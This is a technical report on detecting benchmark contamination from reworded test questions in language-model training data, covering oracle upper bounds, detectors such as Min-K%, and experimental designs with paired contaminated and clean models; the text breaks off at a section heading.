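# Oracle rephrasing as an upper bound for detecting benchmark contamination: what it assumes and what it can reveal

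## Reworded test questions in training data, and how detectors look for them

Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's test questions in a model's training data, either word for word or reworded. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and developers compare language models by the share each gets right, assuming that the models work out the answers. If the questions were in a model's training data, some of its score may come from that exposure, but the score alone doesn't show how much. Researchers have built detectors, which are procedures that score a question or a whole benchmark for signs of contamination. Detectors have the most trouble with questions that were reworded before they entered the training data. An oracle rephrasing test, in which the tester already knows what leaked and in what wording, estimates how well any detector could do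 on these questions.

### How test questions get into training data

Most leaks can happen without bad intent. Developers train language models on text and code from the public web, which also contains many benchmarks and the material they were built from. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 programming tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a real bug report and the code as it stood at the time, and has to produce a change that passes hidden tests. The reports, the code and the human fixes are all public.

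In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, which it had assembled in 2024, and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. One is that, of 138 tasks its o3 model did not solve consistently, 59.4% had serious defects in their tests or descriptions. The other is contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns per task, and all three reproduced the original human fix, or exact details of the task text, for some tasks. The two problems compound each other, because some hidden tests require a function name that the description never mentions, and a model trained on the fix can supply it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because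 a later audit estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

OpenAI's probe tested for exact recall, the easiest trace to recognise. Training data can also hold the content of a test question in less recognisable forms. The table shows four of these forms, using an invented question.

| Form | Text in the training data | Would keeping the benchmark private have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
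| Verbatim copy | "Write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list." | Yes |
| Rewording | "Given some numbers in a list, find the highest value below the maximum, using Python." | Yes |
| Translation | "Escribe una función de Python que devuelva el segundo mayor número distinto de una lista." | Yes |
| Independently written equivalent | "Several players tie for first in my list of scores. How do I get the next score down in Python?" | No |

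The last column applies a rule from *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), which counts exposure as direct, whatever the wording, if holding the benchmark out would have prevented it. The forum post in the bottom row did not come from a leak, so keeping the benchmark secret would not have prevented it, but it can still help a model. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts a training example as a semantic duplicate if it shares the logical core of a test question, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. This definition includes both altered copies and equivalents written from scratch. Rephrased contamination is contamination by any text that has a question's meaning but different wording.

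Such duplicates are common in the training data that researchers have been able to search. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the published training data of the Olmo 3 model, covering all of the later training stages and a 1% sample of the much larger first stage. Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did about 76% of the CodeForces competition problems. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The data also contained verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, until the Olmo team corrected the error.

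*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other sources of contamination that can remain after a developer deletes the exact questions, including solution fragments, records of discussion, and training examples generated by other models.

### The 2023 result on reworded questions

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the standard demonstration that training on reworded test questions alone can raise a model's score. The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They had a strong language model reword each question, and reword it again whenever an overlap check still matched the result to the original. They then trained Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, on the reworded set for 16 passes.

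Its accuracy on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. Training on Chinese translations of the questions and answer options gave 80.9%. On three MMLU subjects, Yang and colleagues also tried word-sequence matching, which flags a training text if it shares a run of ten words with a test question. It caught most or all of the verbatim copies and none of the rewordings. To illustrate the problem, the team's LMSYS blog post, *Catch me if you can!*, began by announcing a small model that matched GPT-4 and had passed OpenAI's own contamination check.

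Sixteen passes over a reworded test set is far more exposure than accidental contamination would produce, so the 31-point gain is possible but not usual. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the reasoning benchmark MuSR at a lower rate, estimated from the Olmo data, of four semantic duplicates of each seen question per 10,000 training examples. After ten passes, three models scored 13 to 17 percentage points higher on those questions than the same models trained without duplicates. In a separate experiment on ZebraLogic, with more exposure, rewordings barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. Whether a question was in the training data and how much its presence inflated the score therefore need separate measurements. *Excess Separability* (2026), following earlier work, likewise distinguishes between a model storing a test item and the stored item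 changing its answer.

### Where a detector can look

*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) sorts detection methods by whether they examine the training data or the model's behaviour. An auditor who has the training data can compare it with the test questions directly, by matching strings, comparing numerical summaries of meaning, or having a language model judge likely pairs. Most developers do not release their training data, so auditors usually have to rely on the model's answers, its continuations of half a question, or the probabilities it assigns to each word. Some services return only text, some also return probabilities, and auditors can run and fully inspect a model with published weights.

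Question-level detectors judge each question separately, while benchmark-level detectors judge the whole set or estimate how much of it was in the training data. Benchmark-level detectors pool questions because individual scores are noisy. A sentence may be easy to predict because its wording is generic, and a single high score cannot distinguish this from memorization. Averaging over 400 independent questions cuts the random error by a factor of 20, so a shift too small to detect in any one question can become detectable in the mean.

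A pooled verdict doesn't identify which questions leaked, and the auditor needs a comparison set of unseen questions that resemble the suspect ones in every other respect. Some benchmark-level tests also depend on how the leak happened. One checks whether a model gives the questions a higher probability in their published order than in shuffled orders. *Excess Separability* notes that this test cannot detect contamination that arrived through paraphrase or one item at a time.

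### True and false positives

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 100 were in the training data, and a question-level detector returns these invented counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The true positive rate is the share of contaminated questions that the detector flags, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of clean questions that it flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Even at this 5% rate, 45 of the 105 flags are wrong, because clean questions outnumber contaminated ones nine to one. If only 10 of the thousand questions were contaminated, a detector with the same two rates would produce about 6 correct flags and 50 wrong ones.

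For a benchmark-level detector, true and false positives are counted across benchmarks and models instead of questions. The true positive rate is the test's power, the probability that it reports contamination when contamination is present.

A detector's true positive rate means little without its false positive rate, and vice versa. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested three benchmark-level methods on 25 models, and the methods got the right outcome in 201 of 335 cases. One method, CoDeC, measures how often a model becomes less confident about a text when another example from the same dataset precedes it. One experiment used 16 dataset-model pairs where the dataset was in the model's training data and 16 where it was not. CoDeC flagged all 32, so its true positive rate and false positive rate were both 100%.

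False positives can also come from the questions themselves. A popular test gives a model the first part of a problem and checks whether it completes the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) ran this test on problems from the 2025 and 2026 rounds of AIME, an American mathematics competition. All seven models tested are older than the 2026 problems, yet when given 80% of the words, they completed 6.2% of those problems exactly, pooled across models. Many AIME problems end in a stock request such as "Find m+n", which a model can complete without having memorized the problem. With 60% of the words or fewer, exact completions of the 2026 problems fell to zero.

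### Min-K% probability, a behavioural score

Min-K% probability is a widely used score computed from a model's word probabilities. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, based it on the hypothesis that unseen text tends to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability, and that text from the training data tends to contain fewer.

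To compute the score, the auditor feeds the text to the model and records the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The auditor then keeps the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

$$\text{Min-K\%}(x) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{x_i \in L} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Here $L$ is the set of least likely tokens in the text $x$, and $E$ is the number of tokens in $L$. Shi and colleagues chose K = 20 after a small search. In a text of ten tokens, $L$ then contains two. If their probabilities are 0.01 and 0.04, the score is the average of −4.61 and −3.22, about −3.91. If training on the text has raised them to 0.20 and 0.30, the score is about −1.41. The detector flags a text whose score is above a chosen threshold, and lowering the threshold increases both true and false positives.

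Researchers compare scores without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Shi and colleagues planted 200 questions from each of four benchmarks, verbatim, in the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model and held back 200 others from each. Min-K% reached an average AUC of 0.86, slightly above the 0.84 for a score that averages over all tokens. The result depended heavily on the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment. When they cut it to a tenth, the AUC on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 0.91 to 0.64, even though the planted questions were still in the training data.

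The evidence on rewordings conflicts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that Min-K% works well on verbatim overlap and degrades on paraphrases. Yet on WikiMIA, Shi and colleagues' own collection of Wikipedia texts, Min-K% averaged 0.72, and paraphrasing the texts lowered it by at most 0.02 on any model. That robustness probably comes from the dates of the texts. The seen texts in WikiMIA are old articles and the unseen ones describe events from 2023 onwards, so a score can separate them by period without detecting any trace of training, and paraphrasing would hardly change a score that tracks the age of a topic. Ravaut and colleagues describe later work in which tests of this family did little better than chance once the two groups came from the same period.

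In a controlled experiment for *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) planted question-and-answer pairs in a small model's training data and measured how far its average word probabilities shifted from those of a matched clean run. The shift was 1.01 times the clean model's spread for verbatim copies and 0.70 times for paraphrases. In this experiment, then, paraphrases left a trace, though a weaker one than copies did. Part of the difference may be because fewer paraphrases than copies passed the quality checks, so fewer were planted.

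### When a detector finds nothing

A weak trace makes a negative result hard to interpret. Anand ran the completion test on a model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Earlier researchers had found that the parent model completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given 60% of each one. The fine-tuned model completed 2.6%. It may have kept the benefit of the exposure while losing the ability to recite the problems. Anand calls the result consistent with a false negative, but not proof of one, and advises treating a clean result as weak evidence.

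Shihab and colleagues argue that if a model's observable behaviour has the same distribution on seen questions as on clean ones, no test of that behaviour can beat guessing, however many questions the auditor tries. An auditor who gets a negative result from a closed model usually cannot tell whether this is the case, so Angulo and colleagues allow developers to enter "unknown" when disclosing a score's contamination status. A more definite answer requires some estimate of how much contamination there was to find. Without one, a negative result could mean that the benchmark is clean, that this detector missed the contamination, or that no detector with the same access could have found it.

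## Deciding what the oracle knows and what its result bounds

Researchers can estimate how much contamination there was to find by giving a tester information that a real auditor lacks. Papers on contamination call this kind of setup an "oracle", but the information the tester gets varies between papers. The table lists five versions.

| What the oracle has | What it may still not know |
|---|---|
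| All of the training data | Which training texts are rewordings of a test question |
| A model that researchers contaminated on purpose | Whether real leaks leave the same traces |
| A list of the leaked questions | The wording the model saw, and how much the leak raised its score |
| The exact wording of each leaked question in the training data | How the model would have behaved without it |
| The true distributions of a detector's scores on seen and on clean questions | Which individual questions leaked |

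*Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (2024) uses "oracle access" to mean access to all the training data. Yang and colleagues assumed the same access in 2023 when they searched training sets for reworded test questions. Shihab and colleagues' oracle instead knows the two score distributions. It can work out the best possible test of a benchmark and roughly how many questions that test needs without knowing which questions leaked.

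Researchers who contaminate a model on purpose also have most of the other information. They know which questions they leaked and in what wording, and they can estimate the score distributions by testing the model on leaked and unleaked questions. They then have to decide how much of this information to give the detector. If they use it only to grade the detector's answers, the experiment measures that one detector. To learn what a better-informed detector could do, they have to give it some of the information.

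### A model with known contamination

Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, used their knowledge of what the model was trained on only to grade detection methods. Their oracle is Meta's chat model Llama 2 70B, which they fine-tuned for three passes on known shares of six benchmarks. The fine-tuning data included all of the MMLU test set and all of BIG-Bench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It also included 50% of the training splits of ARC-Challenge (school science) and DROP (reading comprehension), 25% of HumanEval (Python programming), and 25% of the training split of GSM8K (school mathematics). It excluded the test splits of ARC-Challenge, DROP and GSM8K.

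The team kept the original wording of the questions but replaced each answer with a step-by-step solution generated by Llama 2 70B. Developers often prepare fine-tuning data this way, and the team expected it to make the contamination harder to detect.

They ran five detectors before and after the fine-tuning: Min-K%, a completion test, the shuffled-order test and two quizzes. In the word quiz, the model had to pick the original question out of four versions, three of them with synonyms swapped in. In the order quiz, it had to pick which of four questions came next in the published dataset.

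No detector's results tracked the known shares. Accuracy on the word quiz fell from 60% to 37% on the GSM8K training split, although the model had now seen a quarter of it. Accuracy on the order quiz rose most, from 21% to 36%, on the ARC-Challenge test split, which the model had not seen. The completion test found no exact match on any dataset, though it used only ten questions from each. With about 100 questions per quiz, each accuracy has a random error of up to 5 percentage points, so many of the smaller changes are not meaningful. The drop on GSM8K is too large to dismiss as random error, and accuracy should have risen after the model saw some of the data.

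The Min-K% values fell on every dataset after training. Samuel and colleagues call this counterintuitive, because a higher score is supposed to indicate training. However, the values they print are positive (7.40 before and 5.46 after for MMLU), and an average of log probabilities can't be positive. If they left out the minus sign, the words became more likely after training, as expected with contamination. Min-K% would still have failed to measure the contamination, because it changed almost as much on data the model had not seen. The change was 1.78 on the half-seen training split of ARC-Challenge and 1.73 on the unseen test split. For GSM8K, the changes were 1.75 and 1.65.

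Five detectors failed on one kind of contamination, in which the answers changed but the questions kept their original wording. A better-informed detector might have succeeded, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

### A working definition of oracle rephrasing

No paper appears to define oracle rephrasing as a bound on detection. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* uses the phrase, but is mainly about defeating detectors. It finds that rewording can leave detectors near chance while still raising scores.

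As a working definition, oracle rephrasing is a test in which the tester either knows the leaked questions and the wording the model saw, or can reword every leaked question. Knowing the wording helps the tester detect contamination. Rewording every leaked question may give an upper limit on how much score inflation new wording can expose or remove.

If the definition lets a tester look up the list of leaked questions, the tester will find all of them without examining the model, and the resulting ceiling of 100% is useless. The detector therefore needs the leaked wording without being told which questions leaked. One solution is to give it a reworded version of every question, leaked or clean, with all versions produced by the same procedure. The versions of leaked questions are the texts that entered the training data, while the versions of clean questions could have entered but did not.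 The detector can then measure the probability the model assigns to each version, but it still has to work out which ones the model was trained on. The researchers keep the list for grading the detector and for setting its threshold on a separate group of questions.

### When a better detector could beat the oracle result

Let $Y$ stand for what a detector observes, such as the model's answers or word probabilities, and $I$ for the extra information that the oracle supplies. A test $\phi$ takes both and decides whether to report contamination. The ceiling is the greatest power that any test can reach while its false positive rate stays at or below a chosen level $\tau$:

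$$\pi^*_\tau(Y,I)=\max_{\phi}\ \Pr(\phi \text{ reports} \mid \text{contaminated})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\phi \text{ reports} \mid \text{clean})\le\tau$$

For a test of a single question, this power is the true positive rate.

Extra information can't lower the ceiling. Every test that uses $Y$ alone is still available to a tester who also has $I$, because that tester can ignore $I$. But the ceiling belongs to the best test, and an experiment usually runs one particular detector $d$, which may use the information badly. Two inequalities follow:

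$$\pi^*_\tau(Y)\le\pi^*_\tau(Y,I)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_d(Y,I)\le\pi^*_\tau(Y,I)$$

Neither of them relates $\pi_d(Y,I)$, which the experiment measures, to $\pi^*_\tau(Y)$, the best an ordinary auditor could do. A good detector without the oracle's information can therefore beat a poor one that has it.

As an example, suppose a detector sees only whether the model answered a question correctly. The model gets 50% of clean questions right and 90% of leaked ones. These accuracies come from a simulation in *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026). The detector may flag at most 5% of clean questions.

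If it flags a fraction $a$ of the right answers and a fraction $b$ of the wrong ones, its false positive rate is $0.5a+0.5b$ and its true positive rate is $0.9a+0.1b$. Flagging a wrong answer raises the false positive rate as much as flagging a right one but finds far fewer leaks, so the best choice at a 5% false positive rate is $a=0.1$ and $b=0$, which finds 9% of the leaked questions.

Now suppose an oracle also tells us that half of the questions are hard and half are easy. On clean questions, the model gets 10% of the hard ones and 90% of the easy ones right, which still averages 50%. On leaked questions, it gets 90% of both kinds right. The table compares three rules, each with a false positive rate of exactly 5%.

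| Information | Rule | Leaked questions found |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Flag one in ten right answers, at random | 9% |
| Right or wrong, and difficulty | Flag every right answer to a hard question | 45% |
| Right or wrong, and difficulty | Flag one in nine right answers to easy questions, at random | 5% |

The 9% and the 45% are true bounds, because no detector with the same information can do better. Simple arithmetic covers every possible rule, since the observations take only two or four values and the example fixes all their probabilities. The 5% in the last row is also an oracle result, in the sense that the detector had the extra information, but it is not a bound, because the best detector without that information achieves more than 5%.

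Experiments on real language models seldom allow this kind of calculation, because nobody knows the exact probabilities. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest large-scale equivalent. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given text was in a model's training data. The attack used in the paper, LiRA, requires many reference models, trained like the target on different random halves of a text collection. For each text, some reference models have seen it and others haven't, and the attacker checks which group the target resembles. The researchers trained more than 4,000 reference models in all and describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could realistically achieve.

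This is a reasonable estimate of what attacks that use less compute can achieve, but it isn't a proven ceiling. Against a model with 140 million parameters, LiRA's AUC rose by 13.3% in relative terms when the number of reference models increased from one to eight, and by another 7.6% from eight to 64, so the result with eight was not a ceiling. Going from 128 to 256 added only 0.2%, so LiRA was probably close to its own limit, at an AUC just under 0.7. This is weak evidence about the limits of attacks that use something other than the loss, the measure of prediction error on which this version of LiRA relied.

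Shihab and colleagues give a similar warning about efficacy, which is the gap between a detector's mean scores on seen and clean questions, divided by the spread of its scores on clean ones. Efficacy describes the test that averages the score over a benchmark. A different test of the same scores, such as one that uses only extreme values, could do better.

Research on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one training example can affect a model, has an established way to handle this gap. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) explains that proofs give an upper bound on the privacy loss and actual attacks give a lower bound. The analysis is tight when the two bounds match; otherwise there is room for a better proof, a better attack or both. A measured oracle result is likewise a lower bound on what can be detected with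 the oracle's information, and showing that nothing more can be detected requires a separate argument.

### Three quantities, three ceilings

A contamination test can try to identify the leaked questions, estimate the fraction of the benchmark that leaked (the exposed fraction, α), or measure how much the leak raised the score. Each task has its own upper bound on performance, and we can infer little about one bound from another.

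In the example above, no detector that uses only whether each answer is right or wrong can find more than 9% of the leaked questions at a 5% false positive rate. The same answers can still give a good estimate of α. Suppose the model gets 62% of 1,000 questions right, and the tester knows that its accuracy is 50% on unleaked questions and 90% on leaked ones. Then α is (62 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.04, which means that about 300 questions leaked.

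A detector that does find most of the leaked questions may still leave much of the inflation in place. Chai and colleagues derive the score that remains after an auditor removes every flagged question. With true positive rate $T$, false positive rate $F$, and accuracies $a_0$ on clean and $a_1$ on leaked questions, it is approximately

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)(1-F)\,a_0+\alpha(1-T)\,a_1}{(1-\alpha)(1-F)+\alpha(1-T)}$$

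On a model deliberately contaminated with MMLU questions, Min-K% missed about 14% of the leaked questions at a false positive rate of 10%. The next table shows the formula's results for these rates, again with accuracies of 50% and 90%. These are illustrative calculations, not measurements.

| Exposed fraction | Score before filtering | Score after filtering | Inflation left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.0% | 50.7% | 0.7 points |
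| 50% | 70.0% | 55.4% | 5.4 points |
| 90% | 86.0% | 73.3% | 23.3 points |

The detector is equally good in all three rows, but the proportion of leaked questions among those that remain changes, so the detection rate alone doesn't determine it. The formula also assumes that the leaked questions the detector misses are typical of all leaked questions. If the detector tends to miss the ones the model has memorized least well, less inflation will remain than the formula gives.

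Even a complete list of the leaked questions isn't enough to determine how much they raised the score. Training on some of a benchmark's questions can also improve a model on the rest, so comparing accuracy on leaked and clean questions can miss some or all of the gain. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on newly generated duplicates of half of MuSR. Accuracy rose from 66.0% to 85.8% on that half and to 86.2% on the other half. Comparing the two halves would show no inflation, even though the score had risen by about 20 points.

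In their experiment at a more realistic rate of exposure, scores rose 13 to 17 points on the seen half and 10 to 11 points on the unseen half. Comparing the halves would reveal only 3 to 6 points of an average gain of 12 to 14. To measure the whole effect, a tester needs to know how the model would have scored without the leak, which can't be learned from a list of questions.

Part of a gain may also reflect real improvement rather than inflation. After Olmo 3 was trained on duplicates of MBPP questions, its accuracy also rose on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The model may have become better at writing short Python programs.

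### What a ceiling assumes

*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) groups detection methods by their requirements and assumptions, because a method's performance depends on how well these hold. An oracle ceiling also depends on how well its assumptions hold. The table lists six assumptions and the error to expect in the measured ceiling when each fails.

| Assumption | What it requires | Likely error if it fails |
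|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewording | The new wording keeps the question's meaning and answer | Too low, because the model trained on a different question |
| Typical rewording | The planted wordings resemble those in real leaks | Too high if they are closer to the original, too low if they are further away |
| Correct labels | "Seen" and "clean" questions are what the researchers think they are | Usually too low, because the two groups overlap |
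| Matched clean controls | Clean questions differ from seen ones only in exposure | Too high, because the detector can use topic, date or style |
| A stated class of detectors | The ceiling names the access and the methods it covers | It may not hold for a detector outside the class |
| The same training regime | The test model trained in the same way as the audited one | Too high if the test model saw the questions more often |

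It is hard to produce rewordings typical of those in training data because natural duplicates can look nothing like a paraphrase. One MBPP question asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate in Olmo's training data, a documented function that does the same job with a different algorithm. A language model asked to reword the question would be unlikely to write such a function. But developers increasingly have models rephrase training data in bulk, so paraphrases may be more typical of closed training sets than of Olmo's.

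Labels can be wrong even when researchers plant the contamination themselves, because the starting model may already have seen some of the questions. For example, Olmo 3 had already seen many of the "unseen" puzzles in the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, because its training data contained copies of ZebraLogic puzzles. Shihab and colleagues could not rule out earlier exposure in their starting model and claim only to have measured the effect of the additional training.

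Poorly matched controls have misled real audits. Zarzecki and colleagues found that LLM Dataset Inference, a method that compares a suspect set with a set of unseen examples, falsely reported contamination when the two sets came from different distributions. An oracle test with the same mismatch would overstate the detector's performance, as WikiMIA probably does for Min-K%.

Detectors can be grouped by the kind of access they need, as in the survey by Ravaut and colleagues. An upper bound for one group doesn't apply to a group with more access. For example, the limit that Shihab and colleagues derive applies to tests of a model's behaviour, not to a direct search of its training data.

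The training regime can matter as much as the choice of detector. Hayes and colleagues trained one 44-million-parameter model for one pass over a full dataset and another for two passes over half of it, so both processed the same amount of text. LiRA's AUC was 0.620 on the first and 0.744 on the second. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that earlier work had overstated the attack's effectiveness. When models used standard protections against overfitting and seen examples were only a small share of the candidates, the proportion of flags that were correct fell from nearly all to substantially less, though the scores still ranked seen examples above unseen ones to a useful degree. A ceiling measured on a model that saw each leaked question many times may therefore be far too high for one that saw it once.

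## Building a model with known contamination and rewordings that can be trusted

An oracle test needs a model with a record of which benchmark questions leaked into its training data and how each was worded. Researchers can create such a model by adding reworded questions to the training data themselves. The seven-step procedure below combines the safeguards from published experiments, which differ in detail.

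1. Choose a benchmark that the starting model has probably not seen.
2. Reword every question by the same method, and drop any question without an acceptable rewording.
3. Split the remaining questions at random into an exposed half and a held-out half.
4. Mix the rewordings of the exposed half into ordinary training text.
5. Train the starting model on the mixture.
6. Train a second copy of the starting model on the same text in the same order and for the same number of steps, with ordinary text in place of the rewordings.
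7. Score both halves of the benchmark on both models.

Only the exposed half's rewordings go into the training data. The held-out half needs rewordings too, because an oracle test gives the detector a reworded version of every question.

### The starting model and the split

The best protection against earlier exposure is a benchmark newer than the training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of open models with and without inserted text. The inserted text included several well-known test sets and two that appeared after the training text was collected, one on sentences with omitted words and one on metaphors. Before inserting anything, they deleted 7,540 documents that matched the text to be inserted, less than 0.002% of the collection. Matching can miss reworded copies, so it is a weaker safeguard than a recent date.

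They then assigned each question at random to appear between 0 and 256 times. *Excess Separability* describes a similar design with 0 to 32 copies and points out that random assignment makes the exposed and held-out questions exchangeable. Before training, the two groups don't differ systematically in topic, date or style, which removes the problem that probably inflates Min-K%'s scores on WikiMIA.

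Questions in different groups can still differ in difficulty. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports an experiment that inserted the answers to questions from seven benchmarks at several rates. After much further training, the effect was still statistically significant for questions inserted 144 times and for those inserted at the lowest rate, but not at the rates in between. The researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed to begin with. Testing a clean model on the same groups would reveal such a difference.

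### The paired clean model and the contrast

Let $E$ be the average score on the exposed half and $H$ the average on the held-out half, with subscript 1 for the contaminated model and 0 for the clean one. The paired contrast is

$$D=(E_1-H_1)-(E_0-H_0)$$

The table gives an invented example in which the score is accuracy.

| Model | Exposed half | Held-out half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 68% | 57% | 11 points |
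| Clean | 52% | 50% | 2 points |

The contrast is 11 − 2, or 9 points. The clean model's 2-point gap shows that the exposed half was slightly easier, and subtracting that gap corrects for this. Shihab and colleagues apply the same formula to a detector's scores, then divide by the spread of the clean model's scores to put the result in the same units as efficacy.

The contrast resembles difference-in-differences, a method from econometrics. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to estimate how much a model memorizes during training. It measures how the model's predictions change on texts the model has just trained on, and subtracts the change on texts it has not. The estimate is valid if predictions on both groups of texts would have changed by the same amount without that training. The paired contrast similarly assumes that, without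 the leak, both models would have had the same gap between the halves. Random assignment and matched training make this plausible.

The clean model has to receive the same amount of training as the contaminated one, because ordinary training also changes scores. Spiesberger and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B at a realistic rate of exposure, and it began with 51.2% on the held-out half of MuSR. After ten passes, the contaminated version scored 68.9% and the clean version 59.0%. The contaminated version gained 17.7 points over the starting model, but the clean version also gained 7.8, so that part of the gain can't be attributed to contamination. Shihab and colleagues found a similar effect when they leaked only the answers. An apparent trace of 0.19 disappeared once they subtracted the clean model's gap.

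A single pair of small models gives a noisy contrast. If each half of the invented example has 200 questions and each model answers every question once, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the four accuracies are treated as independent, the contrast has a standard error of about 7 points, so a contrast of 9 points could easily be due to chance. Comparing the two models question by question reduces the error, because hard questions are hard for both. Spiesberger and colleagues did this in their significance tests and sampled 20 answers per question. Shihab and colleagues repeated the experiment with five pairs of models.

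Both models also have to go through whatever later training the audited model received. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) followed a contaminated and a clean version of Qwen2.5 1.5B on GSM8K. The contaminated model's accuracy jumped after it was trained on the test questions, then fell back to the clean model's level as training continued. Across the models and benchmarks in the study, five copies of a test set gave no consistent advantage by the end of this training. Later task-specific training brought some of the advantage back, up to 4% for the smallest model, which a test run before that training would have missed.

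### Checking the rewordings

A usable rewording has the same answer as the original and about the same difficulty, but few of the same words. Judges that did not write the rewordings should confirm that the meaning is unchanged, since a model checking its own work may repeat its misreadings.

Shihab and colleagues built an automatic pipeline for 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. A small language model wrote each rewording and had up to three attempts per question. The pipeline accepted a rewording only if it met all of these conditions:

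- It kept the answer word for word.
- Its word overlap with the original was at most 0.6.
- Two separately trained models each gave a probability above 0.8 that the original implies the rewording and that the rewording implies the original.

Word overlap here is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. In the first table in this report, the verbatim question about the second-largest number in a list has 12 distinct words and its rewording has 14. They share five, so the overlap is 5/21, or 0.24. A limit of 0.6 is loose by comparison, and a rewording can pass while keeping most of the original words.

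The pipeline accepted rewordings for 138 of the 200 questions after 385 attempts. Both judges rejected 175 attempts, the judges disagreed on 70, and two had too much overlap, so nearly all the rejections were about meaning.

Discarding the other 62 questions reduces the number of leaked texts in the contaminated model's training data from 800 to 552, at four copies per question. The remaining questions are also no longer a random sample, because questions that are easy to reword may be easy in other ways.

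Suppose a clean model gets 60% of the rewordable questions right and 40% of the rest. If the researchers remove the non-rewordable questions from only the exposed half, the model scores 60% on that half and 53.8% on the held-out half, where 69% of the questions are rewordable. The two halves then differ by 6.2 points before any leak.

The paired contrast removes this gap, because the gap also appears in the clean model. But it can't correct for rewordable questions being easier to memorize. Filtering before the split, as in the procedure above, keeps the two halves comparable, although the result then applies only to questions that can be reworded. Shihab and colleagues say that a causal comparison of verbatim copies with paraphrases would require retraining every model on the 138 accepted questions, with equal numbers of copies and tokens.

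Some benchmarks allow stronger checks of the answer. Spiesberger and colleagues ran each new MBPP solution against the benchmark's own tests. The MuSR questions they used are murder mysteries that a program builds from a tree of facts, so they generated a new story from the same tree or from a tree with changes that should not affect the answer.

### When a rewording is harder or easier

Two questions with the same meaning and answer can still differ in difficulty for a model. Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) tested this with addition problems in *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*. GPT-4 wrote ten ways of asking for a sum, and the team dropped three as ambiguous. They combined the other seven with 1,000 pairs of numbers and gave the resulting questions to Llama 2 7B. "Find the sum of" was the easiest wording on average, and "Perform an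 addition operation on the numerical values" was the hardest.

They then trained the model on 700 of the pairs, each in one wording, and tested it on all seven wordings. For sums of some lengths, the model did better on unseen pairs in an easy wording than on seen pairs in a hard one. Comparing these scores would mislead a tester about which pairs had leaked. A harder rewording can lower a score even without contamination, and an easier one can hide the drop that contamination should cause.

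Training on the easiest wording improved results on more of the other wordings than training on the hardest one did. A leaked rewording that is accurate but awkward may therefore help a model less on other wordings.

The MuSR rewordings show signs of the same problem. GPT-4.1 mini, which had no extra training on them, scored 84.0% on the original mysteries, 79.8% on the rewordings closest to them and 76.4% on the most heavily altered ones. The new stories may be harder to follow, or some may no longer support the intended answer. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the meaning of the rewordings still needs to be checked.

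Researchers can measure how rewording changes difficulty by giving both wordings of each question to a model that has seen neither. If they do this before the split, they can drop pairs whose wordings differ greatly in difficulty without making one half easier than the other.

### Why the held-out half is not a clean control

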